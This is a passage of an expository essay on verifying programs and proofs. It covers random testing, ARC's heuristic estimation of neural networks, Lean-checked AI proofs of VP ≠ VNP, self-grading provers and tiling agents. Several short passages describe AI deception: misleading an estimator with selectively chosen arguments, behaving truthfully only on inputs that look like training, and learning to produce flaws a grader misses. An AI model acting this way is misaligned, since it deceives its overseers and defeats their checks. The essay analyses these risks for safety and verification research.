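Each check takes about 3n² multiplications, while the textbook method of multiplying matrices takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications compared with a billion. Twenty independent checks take 60 million and reduce the error bound to about one in a million.

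The starting credence that an output is correct is usually high, whereas in the search for primes the starting credence that a candidate is prime is low. If a program gets one product in 1,000 wrong and an output passes ten checks, the credence that this output is wrong is only about one in a million. The user has to repeat the checks for each new output, but they work for any A and B, however unusual, because the randomness comes from the choice of r.

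### Old test results and a new proof

Most programs have no such checker, so people test them on a sample of inputs. In an invented example, a programmer has a credence of 0.5 that a program is correct, 0.25 that it fails on 1 input in 1,000, and 0.25 that it has a fault too rare for testing to find, such as a wrong answer for a single 64-bit number. The program then passes 10,000 tests on random inputs. If it had the more common fault, the chance of passing them all would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000045. If it had the rare fault or no fault, the chance would be practically 1.

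The programmer later proves that rare faults are impossible because any program of this form that fails at all must fail on at least 1 input in 1,000. Assume that such a proof was as likely to turn up whether the program was correct or had the common fault. The credences change as follows:

| | Before testing | After 10,000 passed tests | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.99998 |
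| Fails on 1 input in 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Has a rare fault | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |

The last step involves no new test. The programmer already knew the test results, and learning a logical fact made them better evidence of correctness, much as in Garber's model a calculation made Mercury's known orbit support general relativity. Without the tests, the proof would have raised the credence in correctness only from 0.5 to 0.67.

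The proof also makes further testing more useful. Before the proof, another 10,000 passed tests would leave the credence at 0.67, because almost all the remaining doubt is about faults that no test will find. After the proof, the same tests would reduce the credence in a fault from about 2 in 100,000 to about 1 in a billion.

For programs that compute polynomials, the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* serves as this proof. A polynomial is an expression that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats. According to the lemma, if a polynomial of degree d is not identically 0 and each variable takes a random value from a set of s numbers, the polynomial equals 0 with probability at most d/s.

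Suppose a student claims that (x + y)² = x² + y², and we test the claim with random whole numbers x and y from 0 to 99. The two sides differ by 2xy, which has degree 2, so by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma the chance that the claim passes is at most 2/100. The actual chance is 199/10,000, because the two sides are equal only when x or y is 0.

With one variable, the lemma is the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With more variables, we can group the terms by powers of one of them, x, whose highest power is k. The expression multiplying xᵏ involves only the other variables and has degree at most d − k, so by the lemma with one variable fewer, it equals 0 with probability at most (d − k)/s. If it isn't 0, at most k values of x make the whole polynomial 0, which adds at most k/s, for a total of at most d/s. Freivalds's bound of 1/2 is the case where the degree is 1 and each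 variable has two possible values.

Suppose a program has passed three tests on random inputs, each drawn from a set of a million values. Someone then notices that the program and its specification both compute polynomials of degree at most 100. If the two polynomials differed, the probability of their agreeing on all three tests would be at most one in a trillion. The tests had been weak evidence that the program was correct, but this discovery makes them very strong evidence. The lemma doesn't apply if the program contains an instruction such as "if x is 48,271, output 0", and rare faults usually get into ordinary software through instructions like this.

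### Estimates without proofs

No such lemma is available for a large neural network. The behaviour of such a program depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) expect formal proof to be impossible for many complex questions about these systems. They suggest reasoning about such questions as mathematicians do about unproved conjectures, using the *presumption of independence*. If we know the probabilities of two events and know of no connection between them, we multiply the probabilities to estimate how often both happen. We revise the estimate if somebody later finds a connection.

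Their example is a small circuit with three random input bits. Its last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier AND gates outputs 1. Treating the inputs to every gate as independent gives each AND gate a probability of 3/8 of outputting 1, so the estimate for the whole circuit is:

3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47

The correct figure is 2/8, because the circuit outputs 1 for only two of its eight inputs. The two AND gates share an input, so they tend to agree. Both output 1 for 1/4 of inputs, whereas they would do so for 9/64 if they were independent. Once someone points this out, the estimate becomes 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 2/8.

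A *heuristic estimator* is a program that takes a question, along with any number of arguments like the one about the shared input, and outputs a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, it always gives an answer. A logical inductor does too, but it would start relying on arguments of this kind only after many of them had led to good predictions.

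Estimates of this kind are most useful for events too rare to appear in tests. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation that Christiano leads, gives the example of an AI system that causes a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold at once. If each has a probability of one in a million and analysis of the system shows that they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes a few million samples, but observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

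### How the presumption of independence can fail

An undiscovered connection can make an estimate completely wrong. Christiano and colleagues apply their method to the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, which by Fermat's last theorem has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. For n = 4 the method gives a probability of 2.8 per cent that a solution exists, and for n = 5 it gives 0.14 per cent. But for n = 3 it gives a probability of 1, with about three solutions expected among numbers up to a million. The assumption of independence fails for n = 3 because one solution would generate infinitely many others, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one.

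The method did better on a similar equation, a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has no solutions, while the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, very far apart. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues say that their probabilities allow for chance but not for the discovery of a new connection. A heuristic estimate, like an error bound, is therefore not a credence. Someone who sees an estimate of 1 for n = 3 should still give some probability to a mistaken assumption, and the method does not determine how much.

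A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and nothing more is known about them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator in this way, which is a serious weakness if an AI system supplies the arguments about itself.

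Christiano and colleagues also list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and repeating an argument should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt often estimates probabilities as below 0 or above 1.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025), a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, doubts that anyone can create a formal language for all such arguments, since mathematicians have long used them without one. He is more worried about facts that a network absorbs from its data. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which nothing inside the network explains. But if researchers are allowed to leave such facts unexplained, they might also leave "the model behaves well when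 asked to" unexplained, which could hide deception.

In a 2026 reply posted under the essay, the organisation abandoned the idea that some facts about a computation need no explanation. It now aims to explain everything that follows from the network's weights, and to take only facts about the outside data as given. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning against a particular opponent, more accurately than someone could by playing out a set of games. The new aim separates what needs explaining from what can be assumed much more clearly, but it is harder to achieve.

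### Results on neural networks

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned this aim into a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. The conjecture is that, given a short enough explanation of a network's structure, some *mechanistic* estimator should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. An estimator is mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

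Suppose an initial analysis suggests that the average output of a network with n-bit inputs is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. Under this rule, a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because it counts only those 100 inputs until it is given a structural reason to expect the same elsewhere. As a credence this would be absurd, since 100 successes in 100 random trials are strong evidence about the average. The rule is meant to make researchers find the reason for the successes, which may also show when the outputs of 1 will stop. Someone deciding whether to use the network should consider both the reason and the test results.

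*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that outperformed sampling at estimating the average output of networks with random weights, as networks have when training begins. The inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then, in the main experiments, replaces any negative results with 0.

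Their algorithm starts from the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates approximate values for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. For example, if a number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, replacing its negative values with 0 gives it an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 100 random draws instead would typically give an error of about 0.06. More precise versions of the algorithm also track *higher-order cumulants*, which measure how the values depart from a bell curve, and treat those beyond a chosen order as negligible, which generalises the presumption of independence.

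For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm estimated the probabilities of rare outputs, near 1 in 570,000, with a typical error below 30 per cent. That many samples would usually include no such output.

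The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has yet optimised them for the hardware. A more important limit is that training can make particular high-order cumulants matter, and the algorithm would have to identify which ones to track.

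Progress on trained networks is far behind. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest one his group more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and that a substantial effort to understand one with 432 failed. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It adds that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. Because of this barrier, the group plans to observe a network throughout training and record each structure as it forms.

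Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), says that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance that the group will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 per cent. The results on random networks show that sampling is not always the best method, but they are weak evidence for the second bet because random weights contain no learned structure to explain.

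### Tests that do not resemble use

A program that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year classifies every year from 1901 to 2099 correctly but gets 2100 wrong. If the test inputs all come from the years 1901 to 2099, no number of passed tests is evidence about 2100. Choosing test inputs at random helps only if the range they are drawn from includes the inputs people will use.

The damage is measurable if we can limit how far the two sets of inputs differ. Suppose that in the invented example no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in testing. A fault that affects 1 input in 1,000 in use might then affect only 1 in 10,000 in testing. The chance of passing 10,000 tests with this fault rises from 0.000045 to 0.37. In this worst case, even with a proof that faults rarer in use are impossible, the credence that the program is correct is:

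0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.37) = 0.84

The credence was 0.99998 when testing matched use. If the tests missed the faulty inputs entirely, it would stay at 0.67, its value before testing.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma requires random values for the same reason. A tester who always sets y to 0 will never discover that (x + y)² and x² + y² differ. Freivalds's check is safer because it makes new random choices for every product, so it works even when the matrices don't resemble earlier ones.

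Testing a neural network can itself make the inputs unrepresentative. Christiano gives the example of a model that answers truthfully only when it classifies its input as coming from training. Choosing more test questions at random would not expose this, because they would all still look like training. The same problem affects any system that accepts changes to itself based on test scores.

A mechanistic estimate could help, because the distribution of inputs is an explicit assumption in the calculation. Wu and colleagues point out that a dangerous but very rare event may never occur in ordinary training but could become more common when the inputs change. Someone with a good estimator could change the assumed distribution and recalculate the event's probability before seeing any such input.

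Researchers have no formula for that distribution for real users, so they would have to learn it from samples. The Alignment Research Center considers this acceptable because training has shaped the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has shaped the outside world in that way. This is reasonable for homework questions, but less so for inputs from people trying to make the system fail, because they can choose inputs that the earlier samples left out.

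## A proof written by an AI and accepted by a proof checker

Unlike tests, which leave doubt about untried inputs, a proof covers every case in its statement. In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs too long for anyone to read in full, so people now rely on proof checkers to confirm them. The proof that VP ≠ VNP illustrates what a checker can confirm and what readers must still judge for themselves.

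### From the permanent to 73,000 lines of Lean

The theorem is about sums made from a square table of numbers. Each term in these sums is a product of entries, one from each row and no two from the same column. The *permanent* is the sum of all such products. The *determinant* is the same sum, except that half of the products have a minus sign. The table with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9) has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

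A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. Shortcuts for the determinant avoid listing them all. Even the best known method for the permanent takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026). Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no fast method for the permanent exists using only additions and multiplications.

Fortnow gives the precise version on the blog *Computational Complexity*. An *algebraic circuit* builds a polynomial from variables and constants by adding and multiplying, and may reuse any intermediate result. VP contains the families of polynomials that such circuits can compute in a number of operations bounded by a fixed power of n. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of those polynomials, and the permanent is one of the hardest of these sums, except in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Plus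 and minus are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and a proof needs a different polynomial, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

The new proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a constant. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. With base-2 logarithms and c equal to 1, it is n¹⁰ when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and n¹⁰⁰ when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. One of the proof's two cases uses the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent. The other uses diagonalization, the construction of something that differs from every item on a list. Turing's program D, which does the opposite of whatever H predicts, is built this way.

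Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the formal proof, which has about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI released its own proof, with 440,000 lines of Lean, less than four hours later.

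### What the kernel checks

Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as an expression of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A followed by a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", we write a function that takes a pair and swaps its two parts. If we forget to swap them, the function returns a proof of "A and B", which has the wrong type.

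The *kernel* is the small part of Lean that works out the type of an expression and compares it with the statement. Everything else, including the AI model that wrote the proof, can be unreliable, because the proof still has to pass the kernel. The model's confidence does not affect the check, so a system that checks its own proof this way relies on more than its own judgment.

If the kernel works correctly, acceptance establishes that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the files. That leaves several places for a mistake:

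| Possible fault | What the kernel does | What else can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A step does not follow | Rejects the proof | Nothing else is needed |
| A placeholder stands in for a missing proof | Accepts it as an extra axiom | Lean's list of the axioms used |
| Somebody has added a false axiom | Accepts it | The same list, and a person who reads the axiom |
| The statement does not mean what people intended | Accepts it | A person who reads the statement and its definitions |
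| The kernel has a bug | May accept a false statement | A separately written checker |

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, acknowledges that Lean had a soundness bug. The post also describes OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, about 45 per cent of which came with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error, which is the kind of error that a kernel catches. But according to the post, AI-written Lean code needs further tests before it counts as evidence for a paper's theorem, and in many cases nobody had yet done these tests systematically.

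### A true theorem with the wrong meaning

Lean accepts a proof that 1/2 + 1/2 = 0 if the numbers are whole numbers, because it rounds whole-number division down, so 1/2 is 0. The theorem is true, but it isn't about the fraction 1/2.

A similar slip could affect VP ≠ VNP. Suppose the formal definition of a circuit did not allow reuse of intermediate results. Computing x¹⁰²⁴ takes 10 multiplications by repeated squaring, which reuses each result, but 1,023 without reuse. A proof that the permanent is hard for these weaker circuits could be correct and still leave Valiant's conjecture open. A reader has to check the definitions of a circuit, its size and the permanent to rule this out, but can ignore nearly all of the 73,000 lines. Anthropic and OpenAI also released separate formalizations, and comparing the two statements could expose a slip in either.

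An error in formalizing a claim usually does no harm if it makes the statement false, because no proof will be found. The dangerous errors make the statement too easy to prove. Suppose a system formalizes 100 hard claims, 90 faithfully and 10 in a form that is too weak. If it proves 20 per cent of the faithful versions and 90 per cent of the weak ones, the kernel accepts 18 faithful theorems and 9 weak ones. Weak versions then make up a third of the accepted theorems, although they were only a tenth of the formalizations.

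This matters more now that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves, as Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity in September 2026. Someone who writes a formal statement by hand has to think about what it means. When one AI system writes both the statement and the proof, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers formalized by AI, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements are faithful.

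Axioms need a similar check. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, but a file can add more. In Lean 0/0 is 0, so adding the harmless-looking axiom "x/x = 1 for every x" makes it possible to prove that 0 = 1, and from that any other statement. The Reservoir package *p-neq-np-lean* contains a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP that relies on two added axioms, described there as classical results. P versus NP is still open, and Lean's acceptance of the file shows only that the conclusion follows from the two axioms as written.

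Fermat's last theorem was an easier case, because its statement fits on one line. In early September 2026 Anthropic released a proof that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Anthropic also ran a program called a comparator, which confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. One benchmark on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, also uses a comparator. According to its instructions, one file contains the fixed statement, another contains the proof, and the comparator verifies that the proof is of that statement.

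The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, also searched the files for lines that were neither definitions nor proofs. Lean lets a file change its notation, so such a line could give a familiar formula a new meaning. The files had 13 million lines, too many to read in full.

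Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking its statement. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version. Aaronson wrote on his blog that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the problem since about 2009 and found the paper almost unreadable. She and several colleagues needed weeks to work out the main ideas, but nobody had to wait for that work to be confident that the conjecture was true.

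### Hume on checking the checker

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that checking can never make a proof certain. The rules of mathematics are infallible, but people sometimes misapply them. A mathematician should therefore be no more confident in a new proof than their record with similar proofs justifies. Rechecking the proof raises their confidence, and so does the approval of colleagues. But their estimate of their own reliability may also be wrong, and so may their estimate of that estimate's accuracy. Hume thought that each new doubt must reduce confidence further, until none is left, but that in practice nobody can follow the reasoning far enough for this to happen.

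Applied to Lean, the argument would start with a credence of, say, 0.99 that the kernel is right, multiply it by 0.99 for doubt about that figure, and keep multiplying by 0.99 for each further doubt. With 100 factors of 0.99, the credence would be about 0.37. One standard reply is that endless reductions need not add up to much. If each doubt is a tenth the size of the one before, the product 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × … stays above 0.988.

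A better reply, which goes back to Hume's critic Thomas Reid, is that a second look can raise confidence as well as lower it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a checker is right 98 per cent of the time and that it is right 100 per cent of the time. Their credence in its verdict should be 0.99, exactly what it would be if they were sure of the 99 per cent figure. The theorem may also be true even if the checker has failed. If a person has a credence of 0.99 that the acceptance is sound, and would otherwise have a credence of 0.8 in the theorem, their credence should be:

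0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.998

Doubts about the checker therefore move the credence back towards what it was before the proof, and not towards 0.

Hume's first step still holds despite these replies. A person who relies on Lean has excellent evidence that a statement is a theorem, but not the certainty that the probability axioms demand. Lean can't supply that certainty by proving its own soundness, and this limit becomes serious for an agent that has to trust its successor's proofs. Running the same kernel again adds almost no evidence, because a bug would produce the same result. A second checker with different code helps more, just as colleagues did for Hume's mathematician. For VP ≠ VNP, the remaining doubt is too small to affect any ordinary decision.

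### When the checker finds no proof

Some systems use Lean to choose between several answers to a problem. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied what to conclude when Lean proves one answer but neither proves nor disproves the others. They had a small language model answer 378 short-answer competition problems 32 times each. They grouped equal answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and had a second model translate up to four of the most common answers to each problem into Lean. They then searched for proofs.

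One problem is to find the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the parabola x² = 8y. The correct answer, 16√3, appeared in 88 per cent of the solutions, but the translation into Lean failed. Another answer, 16, appeared in 3 per cent, and the translator turned it into the statement "16 = 16", which Lean proved. A system that always preferred a proved answer would have chosen 16.

Bourigault and colleagues prove that Lean's results alone cannot certify the chosen answer while another answer is unresolved. The results would be the same whether the proved answer or the unresolved one was correct, because Lean does not check whether a formal statement captures the original problem. Of the 1,403 answers in their data, 992 never became a valid Lean statement, so most failures had nothing to do with mathematics. Another 271 became valid statements but were not proved, and 140 were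 proved.

Failure to find a proof can be weak evidence against an answer, but it is a mistake to lower the credence to 0. If an AI finds proofs that Lean accepts for 30 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, a failure multiplies the odds on an answer by 0.70/0.95, which lowers a credence of 0.5 to 0.42.

Proved coverage, the share of the 32 solutions that agree with a proved answer, strongly predicted whether that answer was correct. The proved answer was correct 96 per cent of the time when coverage was at least 75 per cent, but 20 per cent of the time when coverage was below 25 per cent, though only about ten problems in the lower group had any proof.

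Their selector, CovCal, uses this pattern to decide when to *abstain*, or give no answer. It accepts a proved answer only if three numbers exceed set thresholds: the share of solutions with a valid Lean statement, the share with a proof, and the lead of the proved answer over the most common unproved answer. They chose the thresholds using problems with known answers, and required 95 per cent confidence that no more than 15 per cent of accepted answers would be wrong.

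To show that a rule's error rate is below 15 per cent, with at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a rule that isn't, we need at least 19 accepted answers without an error. If the true error rate were 15 per cent, the chance of 19 correct answers in a row would be 0.85¹⁹, or about 4.6 per cent. This minimum applies only to a rule fixed in advance. If we try 125 combinations of thresholds and keep the best, one may pass by luck. A standard correction divides the permitted 5 per cent by 125, which raises the requirement to 49 correct answers in a row. On one split of the data, the most lenient rule accepted only 35 of the 151 calibration problems, so it could not have passed even if all 35 answers had been correct.

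The result depended mainly on the model that did the translating:

| Translator | Problems with some proof | Random splits on which CovCal passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| General coding model, 7 billion weights | 28% | 0 of 20 |
| Specialist prover, 8 billion weights | 79% | 17 of 20 |
| Specialist prover, 32 billion weights | 64% | 13 of 20 |

With the smaller specialist, CovCal answered about 48 per cent of the problems, and 98 per cent of those answers were correct. But choosing the most common answer for every problem was right 91 per cent of the time, and abstaining when the 32 solutions disagreed too much gave 97 per cent accuracy on 89 per cent of the problems. Lean added little on problems this easy. On harder competition problems, the most common answer was right only 40 per cent of the time, so a reliable judge would have been most useful there, but CovCal with the general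 model abstained on all of them.

Bourigault and colleagues checked 45 examples by hand and estimated that only about 43 per cent of the proved statements captured the problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was merely that some number is above 125 and equal to 129. The sample was small and one person judged it, but it shows that true but irrelevant theorems can be common when a weak model writes the statements. CovCal's guarantee also covers only the average error rate on similar problems, not the truth of any particular answer.

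### Models that grade their own proofs

Most mathematical writing is in ordinary language, which no kernel can check. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to grade proofs written this way, including its own. DeepSeek began with proofs that experts had scored 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they failed. It trained a grader whose reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the experts'. The grader could earn this reward while inventing errors, so a second grader checked that the errors the first one listed were real.

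DeepSeek then trained a model to write a proof followed by its own assessment of that proof. The reward was based 76 per cent on the quality of the proof and 24 per cent on the accuracy of the assessment. A worthless proof can therefore earn 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless, but earns 0 if the model rates it as perfect. Without this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate grader easily found mistakes. The finished system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

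A grade of this kind is not a credence. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a proof being complete and 0.3 to it being worthless. A grade of 1 gets an average accuracy score of 0.7, and a grade of 0.5 gets 0.5, so the model does best by giving a grade of 1. Under the Brier score, it would do best by reporting 0.7.

DeepSeek also graded the same proof many times, and in its most intensive searches looked for proofs that passed all 64 gradings. But repeated grading, like repeated failure to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, adds little evidence if every attempt has the same limitation. If one flaw in ten is of a kind the grader never detects, a flawed proof has at least a 10 per cent chance of passing, however many times it is graded. A model trained to satisfy a grader may also learn to produce the flaws that the grader misses.

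### Whether a model's credences are coherent

Another approach is to ask a model how confident it is. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested whether the stated confidence levels behave like probabilities. The results are only indirect evidence about mathematical claims, because the questions were factual rather than mathematical and the main model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, is far weaker than the systems that proved VP ≠ VNP.

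The study asked the model 1,500 short questions 16 times each and measured its confidence in three ways: the model's stated probability that its answer was correct, the relative probability of "True" when it judged the answer "True" or "False", and the number of its 16 answers that agreed.

| | Stated probability | "True" or "False" | Agreement among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
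| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is guessing) | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Average distance of the total over different answers from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |

The last row shows a failure of coherence. Only one of several different answers can be correct, so their credences should sum to 1, but the stated probabilities summed to about 6 on average. The model typically gave one answer a probability near 1, then did the same for a different answer on the next attempt. Someone who bought a $1 bet on every answer at these prices would pay about $6 and win at most $1, a Dutch book that loses about $5 or more. Agreement among answers scores 0 here only because shares of a total always sum to 1.

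A model can be well calibrated and still fail in this way. In a smaller test, the model LLaMA-3.2-3B got every question wrong and gave every answer a probability of 0, so its calibration was perfect even though its credences summed to 0.

Matta and colleagues also tested the rule that a claim cannot be more probable than its consequences. They compared the model's confidence on two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?", with its confidence on the second step alone after it was told who the director was. They reasoned that the second step alone must be easier, so confidence should not fall. Confidence measured by agreement among answers fell on 31 per cent of the questions. Stated probabilities fell less often, but mainly because they were nearly always close to 1.

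The 31 per cent figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model assigns a 90 per cent probability to Ann having directed a film, and can correctly give Ann's birthplace as Paris but cannot give Bea's. If a hint then correctly identifies Bea as the director, the model's confidence in its answer about the director's birthplace should fall sharply, because the hint has corrected a mistake. A fair test would separate out the cases in which the model had already identified the right director. Agreement among answers also may not measure belief at all, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge, because a model's wording varies partly through randomness in how it generates text.

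The sums of about 6 are the stronger evidence because they do not depend on either assumption. Training can improve one measure without changing another. When Matta and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B to reason step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212, but its confidence still varied almost as much between two wordings of the same question. When an AI system must decide whether to rely on its own unproved claim, agreement among repeated attempts is a better guide than the probability it states, though agreement cannot reveal a mistake that every attempt makes.

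## An agent that must prove its successor safe

A system that rewrites its own code could make only changes that it has proved to be improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that follows this rule. A *Gödel machine* starts with a program in two parts. One part interacts with the environment to earn rewards, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the resources each operation uses, the environment and the machine's utility function, which is typically its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

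The searcher generates replacement programs along with proofs. It runs a replacement only after proving a *target theorem* about it:

expected utility of switching at time t > expected utility of not switching at time t

The replacement can then overwrite any software, including the proof searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, only to prove which is larger. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the few seconds needed to rewrite it.

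Not switching means continuing to search, so its value includes the gains from changes the machine would find later. Suppose a machine has a million seconds left and completes one task a second. A replacement that takes 100 seconds to install, then does two tasks a second and never searches again, would complete 1,999,800 tasks. But if the current program would search for another 1,000 seconds and then find a replacement that also takes 100 seconds to install but does three tasks a second, not switching would complete 2,997,700 tasks. The target theorem for the slower replacement is then false. Schmidhuber therefore calls any change that the machine makes *globally optimal*, meaning that it is worth more than waiting for whatever else the search would find.

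His proof of this assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it requires them to be sound, because a consistent system can still prove a false target theorem.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long to find. He replies that people could not do much with such an improvement either. That seems too pessimistic, since people often have good reasons to make a change without a proof, such as thousands of passed tests.

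It is harder to see how the machine could prove much about a replacement that has its own proof searcher. Schmidhuber points out that a proof of a target theorem also covers every later change that results from the present one. Such a proof would therefore have to cover decisions the new searcher will base on proofs that haven't been found yet.

### What the parent has to prove

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this difficulty in a simpler setting. A parent agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system S, that the action will achieve some goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. If each agent can approve the next, the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The parent might reason like this:

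1. The successor takes an action b only if S proves "if the successor takes b, the goal is achieved".
2. The successor will take some action b.
3. So S proves "if the successor takes b, the goal is achieved".
4. So if the successor takes b, the goal is achieved.
5. So the goal is achieved.

Step 4 goes from "S proves A" to A, which requires the premise that whatever S proves is true. The parent could avoid this premise if it knew which action the successor would take, because it could then look for the proof itself. But a parent usually builds a more capable successor because it cannot work out the best action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists reasoning about much smarter agents, called *Vingean reflection*, as an open problem.

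### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Suppose S is consistent, includes Peano arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so some sentence of arithmetic, which we write as □A, means "S proves A".

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is that S cannot prove its own consistency, which is the sentence "S does not prove 0 = 1". Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

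If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "S does not prove 0 = 1". If S proved this implication, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

The derivation uses three facts about S:

- **Recording.** If S proves A, it also proves □A, because it can verify a given proof step by step.
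- **Joining.** S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
- **Introspection.** S proves □A → □□A, which is the recording fact stated and proved inside S.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel showed how to construct such sentences, much as a programmer can write a program that prints its own text. L means "if S proves L, then P", so S proves that L is equivalent to □L → P. Every sentence in the middle column below is a theorem of S.

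| Line | Theorem of S | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | Assumption |
| 2 | L → (□L → P) | Meaning of L |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Recording, line 2 |
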